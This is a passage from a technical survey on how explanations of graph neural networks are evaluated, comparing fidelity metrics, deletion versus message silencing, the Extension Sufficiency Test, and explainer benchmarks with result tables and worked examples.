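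1. Train a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses graphs and reconstructs them, on the dataset.
2. Hold the explanation fixed, and randomly add and delete edges in the rest of the graph to produce many variants.
3. Run the GNN on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that is higher the better the autoencoder reconstructs it, since graphs unlike the training data are harder to reconstruct.
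5. Compare the weighted average of the predictions with the original prediction. The closer they are, the better the explanation.

A simplified version, SimOAR, drops the autoencoder and changes at most a small share of the graph's edges. This makes it similar to the new Fid− of Zheng and colleagues.

To compare metrics, Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers with each one and checked the ranking against the explainers' recall. They call the result a Kendall correlation, but their figures match the share of explainer pairs that both rankings put in the same order, so guessing would give 0.5 and not 0. With six explainers there are 15 pairs, and the numbers in agreement were:

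| Metric | BA3 | TR3 | MNIST-sp | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 11 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Generated replacement graphs | 11 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| OAR | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| SimOAR | 14 | 13 | 14 | 12 |

BA3 and TR3 are synthetic datasets with three motifs, and MNIST-sp consists of digit images converted to graphs. OAR did very well, but the metric based on generated graphs did worse than guessing on MNIST-sp, even though Wu and colleagues had found a rank correlation of 0.943 on the same kind of data. The two studies used partly different explainers and different references (precision and recall), but a metric whose success depends this much on the set-up is hard to rely on.

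OAR took 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds per graph and SimOAR 0.7 to 1.0, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for running the GNN on the explanation alone. Training the autoencoder took up 93.7% of OAR's running time on the 70,000 digit graphs.

One objection to OAR is that users must trust a second opaque network, the autoencoder, to judge explanations of the first. Fang and colleagues reply that SimOAR avoids this problem and still agrees with recall better than the older metrics do, so they recommend it over OAR.

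More fundamentally, both versions test only whether the explanation is sufficient. If a network assigns a graph to a class only because another class's motif is missing, small random changes will almost never create that motif, so the prediction holds whichever edges the experimenter keeps fixed. Every explanation then gets a nearly perfect score, even an empty one. Both versions also favor larger explanations, which leave less of the graph to perturb. SimOAR is therefore most useful for comparing explanations of equal size, alongside a measure of necessity and the score of a random explanation.

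### Judging explanations by how well a new model generalises

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (February 2026), Zhang, Betala and Agarwal also propose training new networks, but with a different aim. They reason that the true cause of a label should remain predictive when the data change, so an explanation that captures this cause should help a new network cope with unfamiliar data. "Out-of-distribution" here refers to complete graphs with different properties, such as heavier molecules than those in training, not graphs with missing pieces.

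They find the connected pattern that an explainer highlights most often and mark every place where it occurs in the graphs of the positive class. They then train a new GNN with a penalty for sensitivity to unmarked nodes, and compare its accuracy on the shifted data with that of an ordinary GNN. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative improvement:

$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{guided}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

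If the ordinary network reaches 60% and the guided one 63%, EGS is 5%. (They use balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.)

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, or 1,120 for each explainer. When they guided graph attention networks with reference explanations, EGS was positive in all 32 combinations of dataset, property and training range in their main results, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. These scores are biased upward, however, because each is the highest score from three shifted test sets. If guidance had no effect and each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest of three independent scores would still be positive seven times out of eight. With GIN on one of the molecular datasets, even the reference explanations lowered accuracy in two cases.

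The scores for actual explainers depend heavily on the step that extracts the common pattern. On the synthetic dataset with triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues trace this to patterns that had shrunk to a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. All nodes then count as important, so the penalty has no effect and the guided network is the same as the ordinary one. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the original explanations were bad.

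The objection to retraining also applies to EGS, and more strongly, because an explanation can score well by identifying what causes the label even if the original network used something else. This may suit a chemist looking for the active part of a molecule, but it is the wrong measure for someone who wants to know whether a network has learned a shortcut. For the network that classifies BA-2Motifs by counting edges, a correct explanation of a house graph marks all 26 edges. If the extraction step kept all of them, there would be no unmarked nodes to penalise, and the explanation's EGS would be zero.

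## What a fidelity score depends on and what it can miss

Fid+ and Fid− compare a GNN's predictions before and after edges are removed. "Removing an edge" can mean two different changes to the network's computation, and the choice between them can change which of two explanations scores better. Both measures can also give a good score to an explanation unrelated to how the network reached its prediction.

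### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

An experimenter can delete an edge from the graph and run the GNN on what is left, so that the network recomputes everything that depends on the edges, such as neighbour counts. The experimenter can also leave the graph unchanged and set the message along the edge to zero, which Di Mauro and colleagues call message-channel suppression, or silencing for short.

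Suppose a node averages the messages 6, 3 and 3, which gives 4. Deleting the edges that carry the 6 and one of the 3s leaves a single message, so the average becomes 3. Silencing those edges instead sets their messages to zero, but the node still divides by three, so the average becomes 1. The two methods can even move the average in opposite directions. Deleting the edges that carry the two 3s raises it from 4 to 6, while silencing them lowers it to 2.

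A node that adds up its messages doesn't have this problem. The sum is 12 at first, and removing the 6 and one 3 leaves 3 by either method. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and silencing give identical predictions if every layer meets two conditions: adding a zero message never changes the aggregate, and the weight of each message doesn't depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both because it sums messages with a fixed weight of 1. (The proof also assumes that all nodes stay in the graph. If the experimenter drops nodes that have lost all their edges, the pooled representation can change, and the methods can then differ even for GIN.)

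A GCN breaks the second condition because it scales each message by the neighbour counts of both nodes. If two connected nodes each have a count of 4, including themselves, the message between them has a weight of 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25. Deleting another edge at one of these nodes lowers its count to 3 and raises the weight to 1/√(3 × 4) ≈ 0.29, whereas silencing that edge would leave the weight at 0.25.

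GATv2, a newer version of the graph attention network, breaks the same condition because the attention weights at each node must add up to 1. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the edge with weight 0.5 raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. In the first layer, such changes to the remaining messages account for the whole difference between deletion and silencing.

The same choice arises when an explainer masks edges. Ying and colleagues' formula for GNNExplainer multiplies the adjacency matrix by the mask, which is a soft form of deletion if the GNN computes its neighbour counts from the masked matrix. The version in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, multiplies each message by the mask after the network has computed the weights, which is a soft form of silencing. Someone who runs that version on a GCN and then calculates Fid+ by deleting edges uses one kind of removal to find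 the explanation and another to judge it.

The choice between deletion and silencing depends on the question. A chemist who asks what would happen without a certain bond needs deletion, although the resulting molecule may be chemically impossible. Silencing is appropriate for measuring how much the network relied on one message, with everything else held constant. But silencing can also put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so it doesn't avoid the out-of-distribution problem.

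### Scoring each ranking under both kinds of removal

To find out how much this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues trained GIN, GCN and GATv2 networks with two to five layers on nine graph-classification datasets, including their own Synth-Dist. They used ten random seeds at each depth, giving 40 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. They ran Integrated Gradients twice on up to 50 test graphs per network, once gradually deleting edges and once gradually silencing them.

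They then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of each ranking, by deletion and by silencing, and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. A logit is the network's raw score for a class, before conversion to probabilities. The fidelity score is the area under the curve of this drop plotted against the fraction of edges removed. Since the curve covers half the edges, an area of 0.5 means the logit fell by 1 on average.

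As the proof predicts, the two kinds of removal gave the same results for GIN on all nine datasets, to within 0.00001. The other architectures gave 11 usable combinations of dataset and network. The table shows how much larger the area was when the ranking was built with the same kind of removal as the test, compared with the other kind. A negative number means the mismatched ranking did better.

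| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients, deletion test | Integrated Gradients, silencing test | GNNExplainer, deletion test | GNNExplainer, silencing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | 1.380 | −0.319 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | −0.141 | −0.705 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.083 | −0.259 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
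| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.230 | −0.021 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 0.093 | −0.045 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.036 |

With Integrated Gradients, each ranking scored better under its own kind of removal in 9 of the 11 cases. The advantage can be large. On Mutagenicity with a GCN, 0.892 corresponds to an average of 1.8 logits. A comparison that tests by deletion therefore favors explainers that work by deletion, at least on GCN and GATv2. In the two exceptions, BA-2Motifs and Synth-Dist, the silencing ranking had the larger average area under both tests.

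The same was true of GNNExplainer in only 4 of the 11 cases. Its deletion version beat the PyTorch Geometric version in 9 of the 11 cases when tested by deletion, and in five cases even when tested by silencing. Someone who plans to report Fid+ by deletion for a GCN might do better with a mask that acts before the normalisation.

These results for GNNExplainer are only exploratory, however, because the edge rankings from repeated runs were often only weakly correlated. Di Mauro and colleagues ran it five times on each graph, with a different random starting point and 100 optimisation steps each time. In a separate pilot, they could not confirm that the rankings had stabilised even after 1,600 steps. A user who runs GNNExplainer once may therefore see edges that another run would not return.

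Disagreement between runs matters less if the ranking stays fixed and only the test changes. Di Mauro and colleagues scored each ranking from the PyTorch Geometric version by both deletion and silencing. The two scores clearly differed in 7 of 11 cases. Silencing gave the higher score in 5 of these and deletion in 2, so no simple correction can convert one score into the other.

The fidelity score also depends on which model output is measured. On BA-2Motifs with a GCN, the fixed GNNExplainer rankings scored higher under silencing than under deletion when measured by the logit, but lower when measured by the probability. On Mutagenicity with a GCN, the share of predictions that flipped was about 7 percentage points higher after deleting GNNExplainer's edges than after deleting the same number chosen by SubgraphX, but the drop in the logit didn't clearly differ.

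A fidelity score even depends on what counts as one edge. GNN software usually stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, and an explainer can score them separately. Removing only one of them blocks messages in one direction but not the other. When Di Mauro and colleagues combined the two directions into one edge, each Integrated Gradients ranking scored better under its own kind of removal in all 11 cases, up from nine when they were separate.

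They ask evaluators to report four things alongside a fidelity score:

- **The intervention:** whether they deleted edges or silenced messages.
- **The output:** whether they measured the logit, the probability or something else.
- **The target:** which class they tracked, such as the originally predicted class or the true one.
- **The unit:** whether they removed directed edges one at a time or both directions together.

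If the research question doesn't determine the kind of removal, they recommend testing both, which takes little compute because the network is already trained and only has to be run twice. All three GATv2 cases involve molecules, and all the evidence comes from graph classification. The size of the effect in node classification is therefore unknown, though the argument about neighbour counts and attention weights applies there too.

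### Why faithfulness metrics disagree

Deletion and silencing are two of many ways to perturb a graph. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) puts the common faithfulness metrics into one template. A sufficiency metric keeps the explanation, changes the rest of the graph in permitted ways, and averages how much the output changes, while a necessity metric changes the explanation and keeps the rest. Metrics differ in which changes to the graph they permit and how they measure the change in output.

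Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, replacing one set of permitted changes with another can move the score across its entire range. Suppose an explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score because no permitted change affects the output. If another graph contains the same explanation but gets a completely different prediction, a metric whose only permitted change produces that graph will give the explanation the worst possible score.

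This proves that large disagreements are possible, but not that they are common. Azzolin and colleagues scored LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three networks that select their own explanations, on graphs with one of three motifs. On a sufficiency scale where 100 is best, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 when the changes included swapping in the part of another graph outside its explanation. When the only change was to delete edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. The order reversed, but these gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs.

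CIGA moved much further, from last place with a score of 65 on familiar graphs to first with 85 on graphs with an unfamiliar base. But the evaluated graphs changed along with the perturbations, so the metric may not be the only cause. On a dataset of coloured digits, the scores changed but the ranking of the three networks never did. Comparing scores from papers with different settings therefore seems unsafe, though rankings may stay the same under a different metric on some datasets.

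### Necessity scores that ignore superfluous edges

Azzolin and colleagues also found that Fid+ can fail to penalise irrelevant edges. When a one-layer GNN classifies the node at one end of a line of nodes, only the edge to that node's direct neighbour can affect the prediction. An explanation with just that edge is perfect, and one with every edge is useless, but Fid+ gives them the same score because deleting either cuts the node off from its only neighbour.

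Zheng and colleagues' version, which deletes edges independently, has the same fault. With their deletion probability of 0.1, an explanation of six needed edges loses at least one of them in about 47% of trials, and adding 14 edges that don't matter doesn't change that chance.

Deleting a fixed number of edges solves this problem. Deleting one edge at random always removes a needed edge from the six-edge explanation, but does so only 6/20 = 30% of the time in the padded one, so the padded explanation correctly gets a lower score. Expanding GSAT's explanations from 30% to 90% of the edges lowered this new necessity score from 54 to 34, while the score from independent deletions rose only slightly, from 18 to 21.

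The number of edges deleted must not depend on the size of the individual graph. Suppose an explanation has two edges, and only one matters. If the number is 10% of the graph's edges, a ten-edge graph loses one explanation edge, which is the important one half the time. A 20-edge graph loses both, so the important edge is always deleted, although the explanation is no better. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set the number from the average graph size in the dataset.

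Deleting a fixed number of edges has its own bias towards explanations that are too small. If an explanation contains only one of the six needed edges, deleting one edge from it always removes that edge, and the explanation scores as well as the complete set. So the new measure still needs to be used with a sufficiency measure.

### Why a perfect score is the wrong goal

Azzolin and colleagues show that settling such disputes by requiring explanations to pass every possible test would make the explanations useless for an injective GNN, meaning one that never gives two different inputs the same output. Every change to the receptive field alters such a network's probabilities at least slightly, so the only strictly sufficient explanation is the whole receptive field, whatever the network has learned.

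The result holds for fidelity scores based on predicted probabilities but not for those based on predicted labels, since a tiny change in probability rarely changes the label. A small explanation can therefore still get a perfect label-based score.

Azzolin and colleagues suggest choosing the metric by the task. If someone might deliberately manipulate the graph, the test should allow additions as well as deletions, though deletions may be enough for low-stakes use in a controlled setting. The metric should compare all the class probabilities if the order of the classes matters, but it can compare labels if users act only on the top class.

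Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) reach a similar conclusion for explanations outside graph learning in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They argue that "faithful" means that a claim about the model is accurate, but a set of highlighted features doesn't specify the claim. The claim could be that the prediction depends on these features, or that they are enough to support it.

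Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Official guidance requires the notice to include every principal reason. If a model would have refused the applicant for either of two reasons, a notice with only one of them would pass a sufficiency test but break the rule. Similarly, a chemist who wants to redesign a molecule so that it is no longer mutagenic needs to know about two groups of atoms if either alone would trigger the prediction. A developer looking for a shortcut in the network may need only one example of what triggers it.

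### Testing metrics on explanations known to be wrong

A disagreement between two metrics doesn't show which one is wrong. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) addressed this by testing metrics on explanations they knew to be unrelated to the model's reasoning. They used self-explaining GNNs, in which an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier makes a prediction from it.

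One of their datasets shows how such a network can go wrong. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and its class depends on whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. Each graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both without edges. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier then needs only the colour of the selected node to predict the class. The network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation omits all the red and blue nodes that determined the class.

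Azzolin and colleagues prove that this solution is optimal under the training objectives of several popular self-explaining GNNs. These objectives reward correct predictions and, in most cases, small explanations, and a single node is the smallest possible non-empty explanation.

The benchmark uses networks trained to give unrelated explanations, so a metric should reject all of them. Each metric was allowed up to 50 perturbations per graph. A sufficiency metric rejects an explanation if any perturbation outside that explanation changes the prediction or makes it highly uncertain. The table gives the percentage of explanations each metric rejected, as a range over three network designs. Higher is better.

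| Metric | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Fid− with random edge deletions | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swapping in the rest of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The metrics fail on coloured nodes for different reasons. Deleting edges doesn't change how many red and blue nodes there are, so a metric that deletes only edges can detect almost nothing. The swapping metric takes the rest of another graph from the same class, which has the same majority colour. Fid− gives the network only the green node. With no red or blue nodes, the counts tie at zero, and the simple network described above puts a tie in the same class as a red majority.

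Fid+ fails for a different reason. The classifier does receive the answer through the green node, so removing the node makes the classifier's output uncertain and the node looks necessary. For a graph with a red majority, the green node can therefore appear both necessary and sufficient, and a score that combines Fid+ and Fid− does not reveal the failure. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity metrics are unsuitable for finding this kind of failure.

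### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The last row of the table is the metric that Azzolin and colleagues propose, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It looks for the largest change in the output over all graphs that lie between the explanation $R$ and the full graph $G$:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. There are too many such graphs to try them all, so the method samples some. It keeps the explanation, drops each other node with probability one half, and then does the same with the remaining edges.

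EST differs from the older metrics in two ways. It removes nodes as well as edges, so it can upset the balance of red and blue nodes that the network relies on. It also reports the worst case instead of an average. If one of 50 variants flips the prediction completely, an average would record a change of 2%, while EST records a complete change. (The benchmark applied this worst-case rule to every metric, so EST's lead there comes from its wider range of perturbations.)

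Half of the wrong explanations on coloured nodes still passed EST. For one network, testing more variants raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, while the other metrics hardly improved or levelled off around 17%. Because the rate depends on the number of variants, a paper that reports EST has to state that number.

Taking the worst case also risks rejecting a good explanation. Suppose the explanation is good, but each of 50 variants independently has a 2% chance of flipping the prediction just because it looks unlike the training data. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather reject a good explanation than mislead a user with a bad one.

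The test for false alarms used explanations known to contain all the relevant information, such as every red node in a graph with a red majority. EST wrongly rejected 1% of these on coloured nodes and 1% to 7% on digits. The swapping metric rejected 35% to 93%, so its 99% in the earlier table is weak evidence that it can tell good explanations from bad ones.

But they had no such check for molecules, where the relevant atoms are unknown and dropping half of the other atoms produces very strange graphs. Some of EST's 94% to 97% on molecules may be false alarms.

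### Cases that arose without manipulation

Azzolin and colleagues also found explanations of this kind in networks they trained normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. The table gives percentages averaged over training runs, while the descriptions come from individual runs they inspected.

| Network and data | Accuracy | What the explanations highlight | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− |
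|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 99 | Green and violet nodes, in one class | 87 | 54 |
| DIR, coloured nodes | 98 | The violet node, in one class | 70 | 28 |
| GSAT, coloured nodes | 100 | Roughly one red or one blue node | 59 | 12 |
| SMGNN, digits | 87 | Background pixels | 99.5 | 69 |
| DIR, sentences | 83 | Punctuation and filler words | 50 | 38 |
| GSAT, digits | 95 | The digit | 2 | 1 |
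| SMGNN, sentences | 83 | Emotional words | 4 | 2 |
| GSAT, sentences | 84 | The whole sentence | 0 | 0 |

The averages for Fid− hide large differences between runs. In the SMGNN run that highlighted green and violet nodes, Fid− accepted all the explanations for that class, while EST rejected 99% of them. GSAT's explanations on coloured nodes fail less severely. A single red node has the right colour, but the network had to count all the red and blue nodes to determine which colour was more common.

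The last row shows that EST, like Fid−, accepts any explanation that includes the entire graph, so an EST score also means little without the size of the explanation.

These cases show that unrelated explanations can arise without anyone intending them, but it is hard to say how often they do at the settings people normally choose. For DIR on coloured nodes, Azzolin and colleagues cut the share of nodes in the explanation from 50% to 1%, which encourages the network to pass the answer through a single node.

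An explanation can also match a reference explanation without being faithful to the network. In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues added corners to images of digits, using a different colour for each digit. Two networks gave explanations that matched the digit with an F1 of 99%. When they swapped the colours, accuracy fell from about 100% to 0.1% for one network and 3.4% for the other. Fid− with random edge deletions rejected none of the first network's explanations and 16% of the second's, while EST rejected 51% and 54%.

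### What carries over to GNNExplainer and similar methods

All of these tests used self-explaining GNNs, so any lesson for explainers applied to an already trained network is an inference. GNNExplainer doesn't change the network it explains, so this exact failure, in which the network learns to signal one class with a green node and the other with a violet node, can't develop.

The weakness of Fid− does carry over to post-hoc explainers, because the calculation is the same. A subgraph passes whenever the network predicts the original class from it, whatever the reason. GNNExplainer searches for subgraphs with this property, so it could find one that produces the original class by accident. Tai and colleagues describe a related problem in self-explaining GNNs, in which masking edges changes the messages around the remaining ones, so a network given its own explanation as input may select different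 edges the second time. A post-hoc explainer's subgraph changes the messages in the same way.

EST needs only the network's predictions, so an experimenter could apply it to GNNExplainer's output without modification. But for the network that classifies BA-2Motifs by counting edges, EST would accept any explanation of a cycle graph, because removing edges never changes that prediction. The test would have to add an edge to show what the network relies on there.

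## Comparing explainers across runs, models and datasets

A metric such as Fid+ or EST scores one explainer on one trained GNN and one set of graphs. Someone choosing an explainer also needs to know whether the score would be similar after a rerun, on another architecture or on other data, and whether a method that doesn't use the GNN would score just as well. Few papers test these things. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* lists what 19 earlier papers measured. Five compared more than one model, three tested whether explanations are robust to small changes in the input, and two tested whether they are consistent across runs. Several larger comparisons have tried to fill this gap, but they don't recommend the same explainers.

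### Baselines that ignore the model

In GraphFramEx, Amara and colleagues compared twelve methods, three of which ignore the GNN. One gives every edge a random score, one ("Distance") gives higher scores to edges closer to the explained node, and the third is personalised PageRank. They tested the methods on node classification, by default with a GCN, using the synthetic datasets of Ying and colleagues, ten public real-world datasets and a graph of eBay transactions.

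On the synthetic data, PageRank agreed best with the planted motifs. It also had the best characterization score, which combines Fid+ and Fid− and doesn't use the motifs. So the edges near a node matter to the GNN on these datasets, and a guess based on position alone is usually right. This makes the datasets useful mainly for identifying explainers that do worse than PageRank.

The ranking changed on the public real graphs. Saliency, which scores nodes by the gradient of the output with respect to their features, had the best average characterization score for explanations of ten edges, although it had been among the least accurate methods on every synthetic dataset. The synthetic nodes have no informative features, so this gradient carries little information there. But Occlusion, Grad-CAM and PageRank gave better sufficient explanations than Saliency on the real graphs, and Occlusion was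 best for explaining the model with a hard mask, though it took about 10,000 times as long as Saliency.

Only Saliency, Occlusion and Distance reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in any setting. Distance probably does so by cutting the node off from the graph. In a citation network such as Cora, a node has about four neighbours on average, so deleting the ten nearest edges will usually isolate it and leave the GNN with only the node's own features. A high Fid+ should count in favour of a node-classification explainer only if it is higher than Distance's.

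On the eBay graph, which has 289,000 nodes and in which about 1.5% of transactions are fraudulent, GNNExplainer was by far the best at explaining correctly detected frauds. Amara and colleagues think this is because it learns separate masks for edges and features, which carry different information in this graph. A fraud team would have picked PageRank based on the synthetic benchmarks, or Saliency based on the public graphs.

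They also evaluated correct and wrong predictions separately on five of the real datasets. Explainers generally scored lower on the wrong predictions, and only Saliency still explained them well. An average over both kinds of prediction therefore depends partly on the GNN's accuracy.

### Architectures and tasks

Longa and colleagues trained eight architectures on six synthetic datasets, four for graph classification and two for node classification. They ran twelve explainers, or ten methods if one counts the node and edge versions of two gradient methods together. (*BAGEL*, the broadest earlier study, had covered nine explainers and four architectures.)

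On average across the architectures, SubgraphX ranked best for both plausibility and fidelity in graph classification, and GNNExplainer ranked best for both in node classification. The best single pairings of explainer and architecture involved other explainers. Gradient methods that score edges did best in graph classification, and Grad-CAM had the highest plausibility in node classification.

GIN was the hardest architecture to explain in graph classification by both measures, yet it had the highest fidelity in node classification. GCN was the easiest in graph classification. Longa and colleagues suspect this is because researchers have developed and tested most explainers on GCNs. If so, an explainer's published score on a GCN will tend to overstate how well it works on other architectures.

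Their overall ranking makes the explainers look better than they are, because it keeps only the best-scoring class for each pair of architecture and explainer. This leaves out failures like those in Grid-House, where explanations for graphs with only one of the two motifs mostly had either high plausibility and low fidelity or the reverse, probably because the networks predicted this class by default. Averaging ranks also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.3.

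On Stars, another of their datasets, ranking explainers by fidelity can penalize correct explanations. Each graph is a random graph with one to four star shapes attached, and its class depends on the number of stars. When Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks only the stars, every network predicted "three or four stars", even for a single star. A perfect explanation of a one-star graph therefore changes the predicted class, and an explainer can raise its fidelity by adding irrelevant background.

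### How much explanations change between runs

*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) compared seven factual explainers, which look for a subgraph that preserves the prediction, and four counterfactual ones. Two methods belong to both groups. It measured stability as the Jaccard index between the ten highest-scoring edges before and after a change in the set-up.

The table shows results for GNNExplainer and RCExplainer. RCExplainer trains a network to select edges and is designed to give explanations that resist noise. "New seed" compares two runs of the explainer on the same GCN, averaged over three such pairs. "New architecture" compares the explanation for the GCN with those for three other GNNs. The "random" column gives a rough estimate of the overlap between two random sets of ten edges in a graph of average size.

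| Dataset | Edges per graph | Random | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
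| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

On IMDB-B, a set of networks linking actors who appeared in the same films, an index of 0.18 means that two runs of GNNExplainer share about three of their ten edges. The 0.80 on AIDS, a set of small molecules, partly reflects the size of the graphs. Ten edges are more than half of an average molecule's edges, so two random choices of ten would reach about 0.45.

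GNNExplainer's explanations changed hardly more with a new architecture than with a new seed. The difference between a single run on a GCN and a single run on a GIN is therefore mostly rerun noise, and is weak evidence about how the two networks differ. Either the architectures rely on much the same edges, or the reproducible part of GNNExplainer's output comes more from the graph than from the network. The first explanation seems less likely because RCExplainer's overlap on Proteins fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the architecture changed.

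Low overlap between explanations for different architectures isn't always a fault in the explainer, though Kosan and colleagues treat it as instability. On BA-2Motifs, different architectures used different evidence, so an explainer that returned the same edges for all of them would be unfaithful to some. Low overlap between seeds is better evidence of a fault, because the explainer is run on the same network each time.

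GNNExplainer selected different edges between runs, but their sufficiency barely varied. Kosan and colleagues infer that many graphs have several explanations of similar quality, so a single run shows a user only one of them. High stability doesn't prove quality, since PageRank returns the same edges for a given graph every time, regardless of the GNN.

When random edges were added to the graphs, explainers with a trained selection network, such as PGExplainer and RCExplainer, kept more of the edges they had originally selected than GNNExplainer, which optimises a new mask for every graph. But GNNExplainer would have lost some of its edges even when rerun on the unchanged graph, so a noise experiment needs that rerun as a baseline.

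The comparison was uneven because SubgraphX was slow. It took 26.5 hours to explain 435 molecules, more than three and a half minutes each, so Kosan and colleagues ran it only on test graphs. They warn that this may have biased its results.

### Counterfactuals that break the molecule

When RCExplainer changed a prediction, it usually deleted only one edge, but it failed to change 91% of predictions on AIDS and 96% on Proteins. CLEAR, which generates altered graphs and can add edges, changed more predictions on AIDS (16%), but it made an average of 165 edits to molecules with about 16 bonds.

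Many of the successful changes also produced impossible molecules. Real molecules are rarely in several pieces. Based on the original data, Kosan and colleagues expected about 233 of RCExplainer's altered graphs on Mutagenicity to be connected, but only 70 were. For CF², which combines factual and counterfactual aims, they expected about 207 and found none. The gap was also significant on AIDS but not on the much smaller MUTAG. Deleting any bond outside a ring splits a molecule in two, so methods that delete single edges will often do this. The GNN may then be reacting to the split, as Faber and colleagues' network for cliques and cycles probably did.

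The chemists consulted preferred a CF² explanation that removed a whole NO₂ group (three edges) to an RCExplainer explanation that removed a single edge. The usual size metric ranks the RCExplainer explanation higher because it removes fewer edges.

### Scoring a ranking against random orderings

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used no reference explanations. They compared eight explainers on ten tasks, which covered node-level and edge-level predictions on five datasets and included regression, where the network predicts a number. For each task, they explained 100 predictions from each of two networks, a two-layer GCN and a graph attention network. They repeated each of the 16,000 combinations of explainer, network and prediction about 125 times on average, producing about two million explanations.

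They measure running time and three other properties, separately for edges and features. The definitions for edges are as follows.

**Stability** compares the scores $a$ and $b$ from two runs on the same input, after scaling both to length 1:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert} - \frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert} \right\rVert$$

**Effective compactness** is the number of edges that must be deleted, in order of their scores, to change the prediction. Lower is better. The count stops at 100 or when the receptive field has no edges left.

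**Pertinence** asks whether deleting edges in the explainer's order lowers the output faster than deleting them in a random order:

$$\text{pertinence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big(C(k) < C_j(k)\big)$$

$C(k)$ is the network's output after $k$ deletions in the explainer's order, $C_j(k)$ is the output after $k$ deletions in the $j$-th random order, and $K$ is the effective compactness. Suppose the output is a probability that starts at 0.9. Over four deletions, it becomes 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 in the explainer's order, and 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in a random order. The explainer's value is lower at three of the four steps, so pertinence is 0.75.

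The results for edge pertinence include GraphMask, which learns which messages a GNN can do without, and Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient:

| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
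| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

GraphMask did no better than a random ordering of edges on any type of task, and GNNExplainer was close to random on all but edge regression. It did much better on features, scoring 0.90 for node classification and 0.76 for edge classification.

A score below 0.5 doesn't prove that an explainer is worse than random, because ties count as failures. If 20% of the comparisons are ties, a random ordering scores 0.40 on average. Putting a random ranking through the same procedure and including its score in the table would fix this, but Nerini and colleagues don't do so.

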